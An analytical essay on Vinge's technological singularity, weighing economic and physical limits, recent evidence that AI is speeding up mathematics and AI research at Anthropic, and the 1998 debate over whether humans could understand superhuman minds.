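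GDP may also miss much of what Vinge had in mind. Trammell argues in *GDP and prosperity across technology paths* that people choosing between two possible futures should often prefer the one with slower GDP growth, because GDP tracks prosperity poorly when technologies differ. Noahpinion adds that new technologies usually raise productivity quickly in one industry after another and then stop, which makes "a whole bunch of little local Singularities". An economy could therefore adopt very advanced machines and still grow by 5%. This makes GDP forecasts weaker evidence against rapid technical progress, though the machines would still need factories, power and places to run experiments.

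### Whether people will pay for more computing

The Australian economist John Quiggin argues that demand could slow progress. He first made the argument in September 2005, after reading Kurzweil's book, and reissued it twice in late 2026. In *The Singularity has been postponed*, Quiggin (2026) says the debate about Moll and Imas's article reminded him of it.

Quiggin (2005), in *The singularity and the knife-edge*, starts from computing power that doubles every two years, which makes it about a thousand times cheaper in twenty. People might use it for much the same things as before, in which case computing would shrink to a trivial part of the economy and the rest would carry on at its usual pace. Alternatively, digital methods might spread through one industry after another, and each would begin to improve as fast as computers do. He estimated that progress in digital communications had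 jumped from 4 or 5% a year to 70% around 1990, a rate at which an economy would double every 16 months.

Which of these happens depends on the elasticity of demand for computing, which measures how strongly purchases respond to price. If the price halves and people buy twice as much, the elasticity is 1 and total spending stays the same. A thousandfold fall in price multiplies spending by 1,000^(ε − 1), where ε is the elasticity. Over the twenty years, spending roughly quadruples if the elasticity is 1.2 and falls to about a quarter if it is 0.8.

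Computing's share of the economy stays steady only if the value is very close to 1, which Quiggin called a knife-edge. He thought the actual value was slightly above 1. He suggested it might stay there because many problems resemble weather forecasting, where each equal gain in accuracy takes a multiple of the computing power used for the last.

A reader of the 2005 post objected that elasticity is an effect rather than a cause. The reader argued that if computers can take over practically everything, they will, and economists will then record a high elasticity, but that the figure will be low if computers can take over only some tasks. This seems right, and it means that Quiggin's argument is largely the weak-links argument restated in market terms. An elasticity measured while computers could do only narrow tasks is a poor guide to what buyers would do with machines that could replace a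 whole workforce.

Funding matters for the next few years because someone has to pay for the computers on which AI might improve itself. In *The singularity and the knife-edge*, Quiggin (2026) accepts that superintelligent agents would take over the economy if they existed. He finds it a little more plausible at present that AI will transform a few fields, such as coding and mathematics, and leave others mostly unchanged. In that case, most of the money invested in data centres would be lost, and construction would stop abruptly.

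The evidence from late 2026 is mixed. In *How Low-Dimensional Is Intelligence?*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson says that AI companies' revenue from customers has levelled off far below what could justify their spending. He also finds no clear rise in the total pay of software engineers, a rise he would expect if AI had made them much more productive. But computing prices have risen. In *Is Compute the New Oil?*, Westenberg reports that Amazon raised the hourly price of one widely used AI chip from $5.19 to $5.97 between August and October, when a chip that old would normally get cheaper. Much of the demand for computing comes from AI companies spending investors' money, so it reflects the sales the industry expects more than what its customers want.

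### Energy, heat and the speed of light

Physics limits how fast computers can get, but the most fundamental limit is far above current hardware. The physicist Seth Lloyd calculated in 2000 that one kilogram of matter could perform at most about 5 × 10^50 operations a second. A leading AI chip performs about 10^16, so its speed would have to double about 115 times to reach that limit. In the comments on *Singularity draft review* (John Q, 2005), Quiggin's longer version of his argument, one reader said that anyone who accepts a limit is only guessing where it lies. A defender of Kurzweil replied by citing Lloyd's result as evidence that such limits are not very limiting. The first reader considered this a better argument than extending the past trend, but still called it highly speculative.

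That caution was reasonable, because Lloyd's computer turns its whole mass into energy and runs at around a billion degrees. Ordinary chips have a much closer limit. A conventional computer must release at least a certain amount of heat whenever it erases a bit, and its wires and switches waste far more. Anson Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu estimated in 2023 that current types of chip could become about 200 times more energy-efficient, which is fewer than eight doublings. After that, engineers would need a different kind of hardware. They have switched before, from vacuum tubes to transistors, but the next replacement may not be ready in time.

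The wider economy would approach an energy limit near the one-day mark. People use about 20 trillion watts, and the sunlight that reaches the Earth carries nearly 9,000 times as much. In the 46-year example, the economy is 8,192 times its original size on the critical day. If energy use rose in step with output, the economy would then need almost all of that sunlight. Nuclear fusion could supply the energy instead, but nearly all of it would end up as heat and warm the Earth by tens of degrees. So the economy would have to use much less energy for each unit of output, or move most of its machinery into space.

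If each doubling takes only 10% less time than the one before, the critical day comes when the economy is nearly 10^26 times its original size. The Sun's total output is about 2 × 10^13 times present energy use. Even if it captured all of that energy, such an economy would have to get more than a trillion times as much value from each unit as today's does, which is hard to take seriously.

The speed of light limits both thinking and expansion. A round-trip message between opposite sides of the Earth takes at least 0.13 seconds, which would feel like a day and a half to a mind running a million times faster than a human one. Very fast minds would have to be small or wait a long time for signals from their distant parts. Machines that spread into space at the speed of light would reach a volume that grows with the cube of time, so each doubling of their territory would take longer than the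 last, and no civilisation could keep its doubling time at one day by expanding.

Still, thirteen doublings are physically possible if people greatly improve efficiency or move industry off the planet. Physical limits rule out endless acceleration and slower hyperbolic growth, but they allow a short, steep hyperbola.

### Futures in which progress levels off

The biologist Gunther Stent thought progress would end long before it reached such limits. In *The Coming of the Golden Age* (1969), he argued that progress destroys the motive behind it. Insecurity makes people want power over the world, progress makes them secure, and their children grow up with less of that drive. He also thought that many sciences had a finite subject that researchers could exhaust, as geographers had exhausted theirs, and that artists were running out of rules to break. He expected a comfortable, leisurely society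 and took Polynesia as his model. His argument about motive applies to human researchers but is much weaker for machines, whose work would not depend on a drive created by insecurity.

In *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, a talk given in San Francisco in February 2007, Vinge (2007) still called the singularity the most likely outcome short of catastrophe, but asked what might happen if people never learned to write the necessary software. In that future, which he called the Age of Failed Dreams, projects that try to use the growing power of hardware fail ever more spectacularly. Buyers lose interest in faster chips that they cannot exploit, so manufacturers slow down and Moore's law fails, although no physical barrier is in sight. Materials research stagnates too, partly because it depended on new computers.

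Vinge sketched three ways history might continue without a singularity. In the first, nations under environmental stress return to nuclear confrontation and destroy themselves in an afternoon. The second is a golden age close to Stent's, in which a smaller population lives well and has thousands of years to catch up on the insights people missed while technology was moving too fast. In the third, the "Wheel of Time", civilisation repeatedly falls and recovers, and its heroes are the archaeologists who dig up old software. Long Now Foundation's *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen?* (2007) reports that Vinge thought the third the most probable.

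Vinge's starting point now looks unlikely. Developers avoided much of the software problem by training AI systems on data instead of writing out every rule, and those systems now write software. But the later steps in his story could still happen if customers will not pay enough for what AI can do, because manufacturers would then cut back on new chips.

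## Whether AI is already speeding up research

If AI is speeding up research, the effect should appear first in fields where the work takes only thought and computers and people can check results immediately. Pure mathematics is such a field, and its pace changed abruptly in the second half of 2026.

### The hundred most-discussed problems

The best count of the change comes from *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong that ranks open problems in mathematics by how often papers mention them. Thirty-two of the top 100 were solved in the six months to early December 2026, more than in the 34 years from 1992 to 2025. The previous record for a single year was four.

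Thirty-two in half a year is a rate of 64 a year. Fewer than 32 in 34 years is less than one a year, so the pace rose at least seventyfold. It was sixteen times the pace of the best earlier year.

The most famous of these problems was the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* reports that Levent Alpöge, working with Anthropic's model Claude, proved it on 20 November. The proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. By the next day, independent mathematicians had confirmed it with several checking programs.

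djbinder found no support for the suspicion that AI is mainly good at finding counterexamples, which a computer can search for by brute force. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of the results humans had found over the previous decade.

The seventyfold figure probably overstates how much faster mathematics as a whole is moving. A ranking by mentions measures fame, and AI companies target famous problems because solving them is good evidence of what a new model can do. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* reports that 28 winners of the Fields Medal, the highest prize in mathematics, objected to this practice in an open letter. Humans may also have been close to some of the answers. Hours after Alpöge's announcement, another mathematician released a 900-page draft proof of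 the Riemann hypothesis that Alessandro Maria Masullo had written without AI. If the proof is correct, AI brought that result forward by very little.

Broader counts show a change that is smaller or harder to date. *Q* (2026), by the evaluation group METR, surveys discovery rates in several fields using every public data series the group could find up to August. New combinatorics papers on the main preprint server rose from 377 in January to 743 in July, but METR points out that this measures papers rather than discoveries.

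The problems the mathematician Paul Erdős left behind would be a better measure, because there are so many. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that the website that tracks them changed 111 from "open" to "solved" between the start of 2024 and August 2025, or five to six a month. Some of those solutions were years old and had only just been noticed. METR also found that the rate had already risen in 2024, for reasons it could not explain, so the baseline for any comparison is uncertain.

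### A harvest or a new pace

At 32 problems every six months, the 68 left in the top 100 would be solved in about 13 months, so this rate cannot last long on a fixed list. The more useful question is whether AI has permanently raised the rate at which mathematicians can solve problems or has only helped solve the ones that were already within reach.

In results released on 6 October, OpenAI's agents solved at least 372 of about 4,000 math problems, all using a single unreleased model. According to thezvi's *New Math from OpenAI*, these included 90 of the top 500 open problems. The agents mostly worked from one standard prompt, and each solution took about three hours' worth of computing on average. The mathematician Terence Tao had predicted in Live Science's *AI is solving 'impossible' math problems* that AI systems would sweep through thousands of conjectures and settle a few high-profile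 ones along the way.

A second sweep with the same model would presumably find much less. It is hard to judge how much less, because OpenAI has not published the list of failures, and the other 3,600 or so problems could be near misses or hopeless cases.

But the range of problems AI could help solve grew quickly that autumn. OpenAI's October results included a major partial advance on the Riemann hypothesis, and the full proof followed six weeks later with another company's model. This is only one problem, and an expert was working on it with the model, but it fits a pattern of repeated advances, with each new model bringing more problems within reach, better than it fits a single burst of progress.

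On that reading, the high rate will last only as long as the models keep improving and mathematicians keep asking questions worth answering. The medallists warned in their letter that solving problems as a test of models could close off lines of inquiry without producing new questions. The supply of questions is not close to running out yet. In early December, two thirds of the hundred best-known ones were still open, although in August the mathematician Bartosz Naskręcki, whose view METR quotes as an extreme one, had expected AI to have solved 99% of current questions by the end of the year.

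Vinge's argument requires AI to speed up the development of AI. Helping mathematicians work faster does not do this, because they do not build the models.

### The pace inside Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the closest anyone outside an AI company has come to measuring the feedback loop directly. Its researchers spent 11 weeks, from mid-August to late October, examining how fast Anthropic was improving its models and why. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), they reviewed test results for released and unreleased models, figures on staffing and training compute, and staff surveys, and they interviewed about 15 employees.

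Their main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests into one number. Naam cites a rule of thumb from Epoch AI, the research group that created the original index, that every five points correspond to roughly a doubling in the length of task a model can complete. A steady rise in points therefore means that task length is growing exponentially. If the index rises twice as fast, task length doubles in half the time, which makes the index unusually relevant to the one-day claim.

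Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to the report quoted at length in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Based on all its evidence, METR thinks that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

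The result depends a good deal on the method. Lorica notes that different ways of analysing the tests give figures from 1.1, which would be almost no acceleration, to 2.9, and that the figure drops to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports the evaluators' cautions that the index may exaggerate the improvement in real work because it covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make almost any later progress look fast.

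The evaluators are confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, and they guess that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of it. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before and AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9, Anthropic would still be moving nearly 1.2 times as fast as before without AI's help. On these figures, AI makes the company's progress only about 60% faster.

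The 80% is also the least secure number in the report, because AI companies were changing several things at once. Epoch AI found that the scores of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, rose two to three times as fast as those of earlier models. Developers had begun to use more computing power when models answer questions, and more reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on tasks and learns from its successes. Such changes in method can speed up progress without any feedback loop. METR accepts that causes other than AI assistance probably played a large part in late 2025.

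Anthropic's staff describe much larger gains. In informal polls, users of the strongest internal model estimated that AI made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. That was double what they had reported a few months earlier with a previous model. The evaluators rightly treated the polls as very weak evidence. People are poor judges of how long a job would have taken them without help, and a person who works faster may spend more time waiting for colleagues or computers.

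An earlier calculation by METR (2026) used the amount of code instead. Anthropic's researchers were producing eight times as much code as before. If they had spent half their time coding, and the new code was as good and as concise as the old, then in a standard economic model their total output would rise to about 2.8 times its earlier level (the square root of eight). This result depends heavily on the assumption about quality, since AI systems can easily write more lines than a task needs.

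The figures at least fall in a believable order. People at the company feel 12 times as productive, produce eight times as much code, and may get nearly three times as much research done, while the company's models improve about twice as fast. The gain shrinks at each step from the individual's work to the finished model, as one would expect if parts of the process still run at their old speed.

Outsiders cannot check most of this. Anthropic had the right to remove anything confidential from the report, and it removed most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish defended this in a statement quoted by KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, saying that details of what drove the speed-up were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. He agreed with many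 of the conclusions, but said it was "hard to say exactly how much" AI was helping.

Anthropic may have been underestimating the effect. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the company's early warning threshold by mid-July. thezvi notes that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

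### Naam's case that no explosion is visible

Ramez Naam, who thinks the feedback loop is several times too weak to sustain itself, argued in late September that AI progress showed no sign of accelerating. He relied on public results, which, as thezvi accepts, can still be read as a single jump followed by the old rate of progress. This part of his case has become less convincing because Anthropic's unreleased models break that pattern.

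His argument about autonomy has held up better. Naam uses OpenAI's figures on how often its models complete research tasks without help. They succeeded on 86% of tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes. Over the first seven months of 2026, the longest tasks they could complete 80% of the time were ones that took a person about 15 minutes. On the coding tasks METR uses for its ratings, the model Claude Mythos Preview reached 80% on tasks that take a person three hours, and extending the trend to newer models gives estimates of four to eleven hours.

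Some gap is to be expected because the tasks differ, but this one is large. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026), a follow-up from November, added figures from Google. By then, estimates based on test scores were 33 times as long as the horizon OpenAI measured on its own research tasks and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam also found that OpenAI's horizon had grown much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied.

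If a model completes each 15-minute step correctly 80% of the time and never detects its mistakes, it will complete an eight-hour day of 32 steps less than once in a thousand attempts. Real systems do detect some of their mistakes, so this calculation underestimates them, but an AI would need to be far more reliable than 80% per step to do months of research alone.

Naam and the evaluators at METR agree more than their conclusions suggest. Anthropic's employees told the evaluators that AI speeds up their research mainly as an assistant. An Anthropic chart that Naam discusses shows AI collaborating on or leading more than 90% of the company's research tasks and completing none of them alone. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reserves the term "recursive self-improvement" for a system that can design and develop its own successor without people, and states that the company has not reached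 that point.

So Anthropic may well have doubled its pace while people still did the work that AI could not. How much faster it could go is still disputed. The evaluators saw no evidence of a bottleneck that would stop further progress in the next 12 months, whether in ideas, data or computing power. But they changed their minds about the bottlenecks several times as more information arrived, and they say they are not confident in the assessment.

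### Whether AI research is like mathematics

Dwarkesh Patel thinks AI will soon improve at AI research as it has at mathematics. In a passage Noahpinion quotes, he points out that in 2023 a model could not reliably add four-digit numbers, and that three years later AI settled a famous problem in 88 hours. He attributes this to AI's enormous persistence and its ability to connect ideas from neighbouring fields. In his view, AI surpasses the best humans within a few years wherever it can practise thousands of times and have its answers checked, and AI research allows the same kind of practice.

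The argument depends on how easy it is to check an idea in AI research. Lean can quickly check whether a proof is valid. But researchers have to train a model to test a new training method, which takes time and money, and a method that helps a small model may not help a large one. They also have to choose what to try.

Public contests in AI research provide a fairly direct test because their results are quick to check. In one, entrants compete to train a small language model to a set standard as fast as possible on fixed hardware. By August 2026, AI had made five of the contributions, which METR judged a fairly small share of the overall progress. In another, an AI system cut the record time for training an image classifier by about 23%, which was not unusual by past standards. If Patel is right, progress in these contests should have surged as it did in mathematics, and METR calls it "somewhat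 of a puzzle" that it had not.

Companies may be keeping their best methods secret, and Anthropic has limited how much its public models help with building advanced AI. The August survey also went out of date quickly. It listed fast matrix multiplication, the operation that takes up most of the computing in AI, among the areas without acceleration. Mathematicians measure the problem's difficulty with an exponent, and six improvements since 2010 had together lowered the record by 0.0024. The results that OpenAI released in October lowered it from about 2.37 to 2.25, about fifty times as much. thezvi adds that nobody has yet found a case where the new method is faster in practice.

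Anthropic has published an experiment that favours Patel. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, AI agents closed 97% of a performance gap on a research task, using a total of 800 hours and about $18,000 of computing. Two human researchers closed 23% of it in a week. The agents worked about ten times as many hours, but few companies would choose the two humans at that price. In another Anthropic experiment, Claude chose the next step at difficult moments in real research sessions. Its choices held up against the researcher's 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% of the time in April 2026.

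In the first of these experiments, the agents worked towards a measurable goal that people had set. The second tested judgement, but only one step at a time. In a runaway loop, AI would have to run its own research, making a long series of such judgements well and deciding which questions are worth asking.

Understanding AI suggests that solving the Riemann hypothesis may resemble the mathematical optimisation that makes AI models more capable. If so, the proof could foreshadow faster progress within months. Alternatively, this kind of skill may not carry over far beyond mathematics and coding. The training contests are evidence against the first possibility, since they involve the same kind of optimisation and had shown no clear acceleration by August, but the most striking results in mathematics came later.

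### Other fields

Most of science has no comparable measure. METR observes that physicists, chemists and biologists judge one another's work by its quality, which no single number sums up. The existing numbers mostly come from problems whose answers are easy to check. Naam expects AI to master these same problems, because machines can practise on them entirely in software, without waiting for people or the physical world. The measured speed-ups therefore probably overstate how much AI is speeding up laboratory research.

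Even where computers can score the results, the pace of progress varies widely. Stockfish, an open-source chess program, gained about 50 Elo points a year on fixed hardware between 2013 and 2026, with no sign of acceleration. Gurobi, a commercial program for optimisation problems, became between 0.6% and 13.1% faster with each yearly release from 2022 to 2025, though the 2026 release could differ.

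The search for security flaws in software is at the other extreme. METR counted 39 newly disclosed flaws in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, by 5 August 2026, compared with six in the whole of 2025, which is about 11 times the 2025 rate. For Microsoft's products, the rate was about 2.5 times the earlier one. But the more serious categories of flaw generally grew more slowly than the rest. In one database, the number of flaws that attackers were known to be using rose by only 10% in half a year, while total disclosures rose by 45%.

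METR offers several possible reasons why AI has sped up some fields much more than others, including how much people spend on AI in each field, how well the problems suit it, and how much of the progress people disclose. Anthropic alone has promised up to $100 million in free use of one of its models for finding and fixing software flaws. Part of the acceleration in software security may therefore reflect a burst of spending that may not continue at the same rate.

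### The distance to one day

An economy that now doubles every 23 years would have to grow about 8,400 times as fast for one day to match all earlier history. The table compares the measured speed-ups with that figure.

| What sped up | Speed-up | Further speed-up needed to reach 8,400 |
|---|---|---|
| Improvement of Anthropic's models | 1.9 | 4,400 |
| Output of Anthropic's researchers, estimated from code | 2.8 | 3,000 |
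| Disclosure of flaws in OpenSSL | 11 | 770 |
| Productivity of Anthropic's staff, by their own estimate | 12 | 700 |
| Solution of the 100 most-discussed mathematical problems | At least 70 | At most 120 |

None of these is a speed-up of the economy, and the largest come from the narrowest measures. Quantities that already grow quickly are closer to doubling in a day. Something that doubles every four months would need to grow about 120 times as fast.

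Anthropic's result is the smallest in the table but matters most to Vinge's argument, because it is the only one in which faster research helps to build the next AI that does research. A doubling of the pace corresponds to one of the 13 halvings of the doubling time that the economy would need. If Anthropic's pace kept doubling every year, it would take another 12 years to reach 8,192 times its level before October 2025. A true runaway would get there sooner, but Anthropic's pace has doubled only once so far.

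## Whether humans could understand a superhuman world

Evidence about the speed of progress does not settle whether people could understand the result, because a world can become hard to understand without changing quickly. In the 1998 posts by Finney and colleagues, Damien Sullivan imagined human beings dissolving into an inhuman soup of thinking abilities, which would leave a novelist no characters to write about, while an economist saw only a modest rise in national income. Vinge noticed that the other participants most often attacked the part of his theory about whether people could understand such a world.

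### Goldfish, walls and merging minds

Vinge's case rests mainly on an analogy with animals. His 1993 essay compares humans with "the lower animals" in general. He later gave a specific example in a 2008 interview, published after his death in *Remembering Vernor Vinge* (Orban, 2024), saying that a goldfish could not understand what he and his interviewer were doing that afternoon. A goldfish has no concept of a question or a listener, and no explanation could give it one.

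Vinge thought his fellow science fiction writers were already running into a limit of this kind. Writers of "hard" science fiction try to describe in detail what technology could do, and Vinge reported that more and more of them felt "an opaque wall across the future". They had once set their strangest inventions millions of years ahead, but now their most careful extrapolations led to something unknowable in the near future. He had also heard comic-book writers worry about how to draw spectacular effects once ordinary technology could produce anything visible.

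The difficulty of writing novels about superhuman beings is weak evidence that humans couldn't understand their world, because a story needs characters whose wishes readers can share. Biologists understand bacteria quite well, although it would also be hard to write a novel about them.

Vinge's better argument is about what a mind is. People usually assume that each mind is a single thing that stays in one head and communicates slowly with others. Speech carries a few dozen bits a second, while Vinge guessed that a direct link into the optic nerve might carry about a million. He expected strongly superhuman minds to communicate at whatever rate suited them, sometimes far faster than speech or writing. They might copy and merge pieces of themselves, and a self might grow to deal with a hard problem and shrink afterwards.

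Ordinary morality would fit badly with minds that can split and merge. If one makes a promise and then splits into four, and one of the four breaks it, it is unclear whom to blame. If the four later merge, it is unclear whether anyone has died. Vinge thought the new era would be "simply too different to fit into the classical frame of good and evil", which assumes separate minds that do not change. He did not think ethics would end, though, and suggested that rules might distinguish self from others by the bandwidth of the connection between them. He also liked an idea he attributed to Good, that people should treat their inferiors as they would want their superiors to treat them.

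Vinge looked to bacteria and companies for models of these minds in a short 1996 essay, which he attached to his replies in the debate. Bacteria of very different types swap genes, so a useful solution can outlive the type in which it arose. Companies merge, split and go bankrupt, but their people and knowledge mostly carry on elsewhere. He imagined a worldwide network of billions of nodes, many of them superhuman. The nodes would join into very large selves to work on a hard problem and then break up into "smaller souls".

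A reader can follow the essay in a few minutes, which rather undermines the word "unknowable". But the essay leaves readers with a different kind of ignorance, because it gives little sense of what it would be like to be one of the souls it describes.

### Where the black hole misleads

In 1983 Vinge compared the coming transition to the centre of a black hole, but by 2008 he was talking about an "event horizon", which is a different part of a black hole. The event horizon is the boundary within which nothing, including light, can escape. The singularity lies at the centre, where the equations of general relativity give infinite values and are no longer useful. The equations still work at the horizon, and an astronaut who fell into a large enough black hole would notice nothing special on crossing it.

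The centre of a black hole is the better comparison for what Vinge said he meant, the failure of a model. When their theory fails there, physicists conclude that they need a better one, not that nobody can ever know what happens. The comparison therefore supports the claim that present ideas will fail, but not the claim that every idea humans could have will fail too.

Like a horizon, a limit on understanding can depend on where the observer stands. Moravec made this point to Vinge when they first met, in 1982. Vinge told Orban that Moravec, who said he intended "to ride that curve", agreed with everything except the word "singularity", because someone who took part in the change would find it smooth and intelligible.

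For people who stay behind, a black hole's horizon is a bad comparison. Nothing comes out of a black hole, whereas superhuman minds could publish, answer questions and draw diagrams. If they were willing to explain themselves and humans still failed to understand, the cause would have to be a limit on human understanding, and the comparison with a black hole is no evidence that such a limit exists.

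### Three meanings of "incomprehensible"

People who call the future incomprehensible may mean that humans could not discover how it works by themselves, or that humans could not understand it even with a good teacher. Or they may mean that humans could understand an explanation of it but could not imagine living in it.

People often understand something in one sense but not in another. Thousands of physics students follow a course in general relativity every year, though hardly any of them could have discovered it. Engineers understand a bat's sonar well enough to build their own, but they have very little idea what it is like to find a moth with it. Bostrom drew this last distinction in 1998, when he granted that people might know that a future universe was full of bliss without knowing how the bliss would feel. In that respect, he said, superhuman minds could be as incomprehensible to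 people as people are to goldfish.

Vinge's merging minds are mainly hard to imagine. His comparison of humans to goldfish requires a stronger claim, that humans could not follow an explanation even with help. Most people already cannot discover most subjects' findings on their own, and nobody calls physics unknowable for that reason.

### Why goldfish do not understand people

Hanson thought Vinge's goldfish comparison was mistaken. It assumes that creatures cannot understand anything much more intelligent than themselves. Hanson argued that goldfish do not understand people because they seem incapable of abstract thought about anything. Theories of language, logic and computation all distinguish narrow systems, which can express only a few kinds of thing, from general ones, which can express a vast range. Hanson thought that humans became general when they acquired language, and that from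 then on, how well one mind understands another depends mainly on how much it knows about minds.

He offered computers as the opposite case. He wrote that some of the programs of 1998 were "really stupid" but could understand almost anything if a person explained it in enough detail. This is his weakest step, because a program that stores a sentence about grief and draws correct inferences from it understands grief only in a very limited sense. If humans understood superhuman minds no better than that, Vinge could reasonably say he had been right.

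Six weeks before the debate, Hanson (1998), in *Incomprehensible Minds*, had put the burden of proof on those who call superhuman minds incomprehensible. He argued that people can use the existing sciences of mind to imagine many possible minds and ask which of them someone would want to build. Anyone who calls superhuman minds incomprehensible must therefore think that these sciences miss the most important concepts, and that unimaginable creatures will appear, and matter most, before many of the imaginable ones exist. Hanson thought that enough people with enough time could understand just about anything important, though he admitted that the apparent generality of human thought had "seduced" him.

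The phrase "enough people" matters because groups already understand things that no single member does. Sullivan had heard that no one person fully understands a Boeing 747 or Microsoft Excel. He concluded that, in terms of superhuman achievements, the singularity had already happened, and that companies and markets were the superhuman minds.

Hanson's point about abstraction seriously weakens the analogy, but humans might still lack some further ability of that kind and be unable to notice, just as a goldfish cannot notice that it lacks abstract thought. Nobody in the debate described such an ability, and Vinge conceded that he had no "killer argument" against Hanson, only an intuition.

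Finney asked what it would mean for an insect to understand people. Insects probably do not understand anything, so Finney considered the working model of the world that evolution has built into their instincts. A butterfly's model includes flowers, hunger and large animals to avoid. Some people do try to catch butterflies, so the model is correct about humans at that basic level. Lice, fleas and cockroaches have thrived alongside people for a very long time. By analogy, humans might draw some simple, correct conclusions about superhuman minds without coming close to understanding their thoughts.

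This is a good reply to anyone who says that humans could know nothing at all about such minds, but it is less comforting than it sounds. Butterflies evolved over millions of years to avoid large animals, and that did not prepare them for insecticide. Finney also argues only that behaviour can be predicted without being understood, which is a weaker claim than Hanson's.

### Given time and memory

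Sullivan doubted that any ability lies beyond human reach, reasoning that "if the computer can emulate me, I can emulate the computer." In 1936 Alan Turing described a simple imaginary machine that can carry out any step-by-step calculation, given enough time and memory. A person with pencil and paper can do the same by following the machine's rules. So if a superhuman mind runs on a computer, a person could in principle work through every step of its thinking.

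He found it slightly incoherent to rely on Turing's work to argue that machines can think and then suppose that their thoughts would go beyond anything Turing's machine could do. He thought a superhuman mind would differ from a human one the way a computer with a large memory differs from one with a small memory. A difference in kind would be like the one between a computer and a wristwatch, and he saw no evidence of such a difference above the human level, though he added that he might never know if he was wrong.

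The physicist David Deutsch, a founder of quantum computing, later made a similar argument about explanations. *david deutsch on universal explainers and ai*, a discussion on LessWrong, quotes his book *The Beginning of Infinity*, in which he responds to the astrophysicist Martin Rees's suggestion that parts of reality might be beyond human brains, as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee. Deutsch says this cannot be so. If people lack only speed and memory, computers can supply both, just as pencil and paper have helped for centuries.

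In Patel's interview *David Deutsch*, Deutsch argues that even if other minds had special hardware for concepts that humans lack, a person could gain the same ability by being fitted with an artificial device. Any such hardware must be a kind of computer, he says, so the device could calculate the signals the hardware would send to the rest of the brain, and send them itself.

Patel doubted that anyone could expand a brain's speed and memory so easily. He also asked whether the many American adults who cannot find the expiry date on a driver's licence could explain quantum computing. Deutsch said they could if they acquired the necessary knowledge and ways of thinking, and compared them to a man who would like to speak Mandarin but does not want it enough to learn. He guessed that even an ape could have a fully human intellect if someone made intricate changes to its neurons.

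This use of "can understand" is too broad, because it includes what a mind could understand only after being altered. An ape that could follow quantum theory after someone rewired its brain still cannot follow it now. Vinge had allowed that clever rewiring might also improve his dog's mind, and he did not think this threatened his argument.

Without new hardware, a person who did one operation a second by hand, without sleeping, would need more than 300 million years to reproduce one second of a leading AI chip's work. Sullivan acknowledged the difficulty by adding the condition "unless we run out of memory". He also allowed that a detailed understanding might be obsolete by the time people reached it, as if an old processor were trying to crack codes that a far newer one changed every day. This concedes most of Vinge's argument as it applies to people who have to live alongside superhuman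 minds.

Finishing the calculation would not guarantee understanding either. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion cites the Ackermann function, which grows so fast that its value at (4, 2) has 19,729 digits. The commenter could probably compute its value at (5, 5) with an infinite notebook and infinite time, but this would have little to do with being able to make sense of the result. The philosopher John Searle made a related point by imagining a man in a closed room who answers questions in Chinese by following written rules. The man's answers may be perfect even though he knows no Chinese and doesn't understand them.

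Yet people often understand a calculation without repeating it. A chess program may examine millions of positions before it moves, but a player can still see afterwards that the move trapped a knight. A willing superhuman teacher might summarize its reasoning in the same way. Turing's result does not guarantee that a short explanation always exists, or that a person could understand it, and this seems to be where Vinge and his critics actually disagree.

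Deutsch's own answer is that people could expand their brains. Another participant in the LessWrong discussion accepts that, with gradual additions to the brain, a future self could come to understand anything, but argues that it could not explain everything to the present self. The participant says that, as a small child, they could have learned to manipulate the symbols of logic, but would not have known why the rules worked or been able to work them out again after forgetting them. The example also supports Deutsch, because children grow up and can then understand the rules. His argument gives some reason to think that any explanation could be understood by some possible descendant of humanity, but it does little to show whether people as they are now could keep up.

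### What Vinge gave up

In 1998 Vinge softened "completely unknowable", his phrase in a Wired interview recorded in the Elon/Pew Predictions Database, to "qualitatively less understandable". This mostly satisfied Hanson, who accepted that Vinge did not literally mean "unknowable" and found the new phrase hard to object to. That is partly because it claims so little, since a jet airliner is already less understandable to its passengers than a cart was. The claim depends on the word "qualitatively", and Vinge did not say how anyone could recognise a difference in quality.

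Vinge also moved towards Hanson's picture of what a superhuman mind might be. Over the previous five or ten years, he had found a "more level-headed view" increasingly plausible, in which the self-aware part of the mind would be no cleverer than a person but would have extraordinarily good intuition, because the mind would coordinate vast amounts of information below the level of awareness. People might find it quite easy to talk to. They would not understand how it arrived at its best ideas, and it might not either.

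Vinge wrote in the same reply that his intuition still supported the strong version, and in 2008 he told Orban that he was probably more on the side of the event horizon than most people. He added that the point might be moot if humans became smarter along the way.

Another participant, Michael Lorrey, had based his position on that possibility. He argued that the singularity is a horizon that recedes as people approach it. In his view, technology increases people's intelligence and lets them see further ahead, and they always regard themselves as human and the singularity as still to come.

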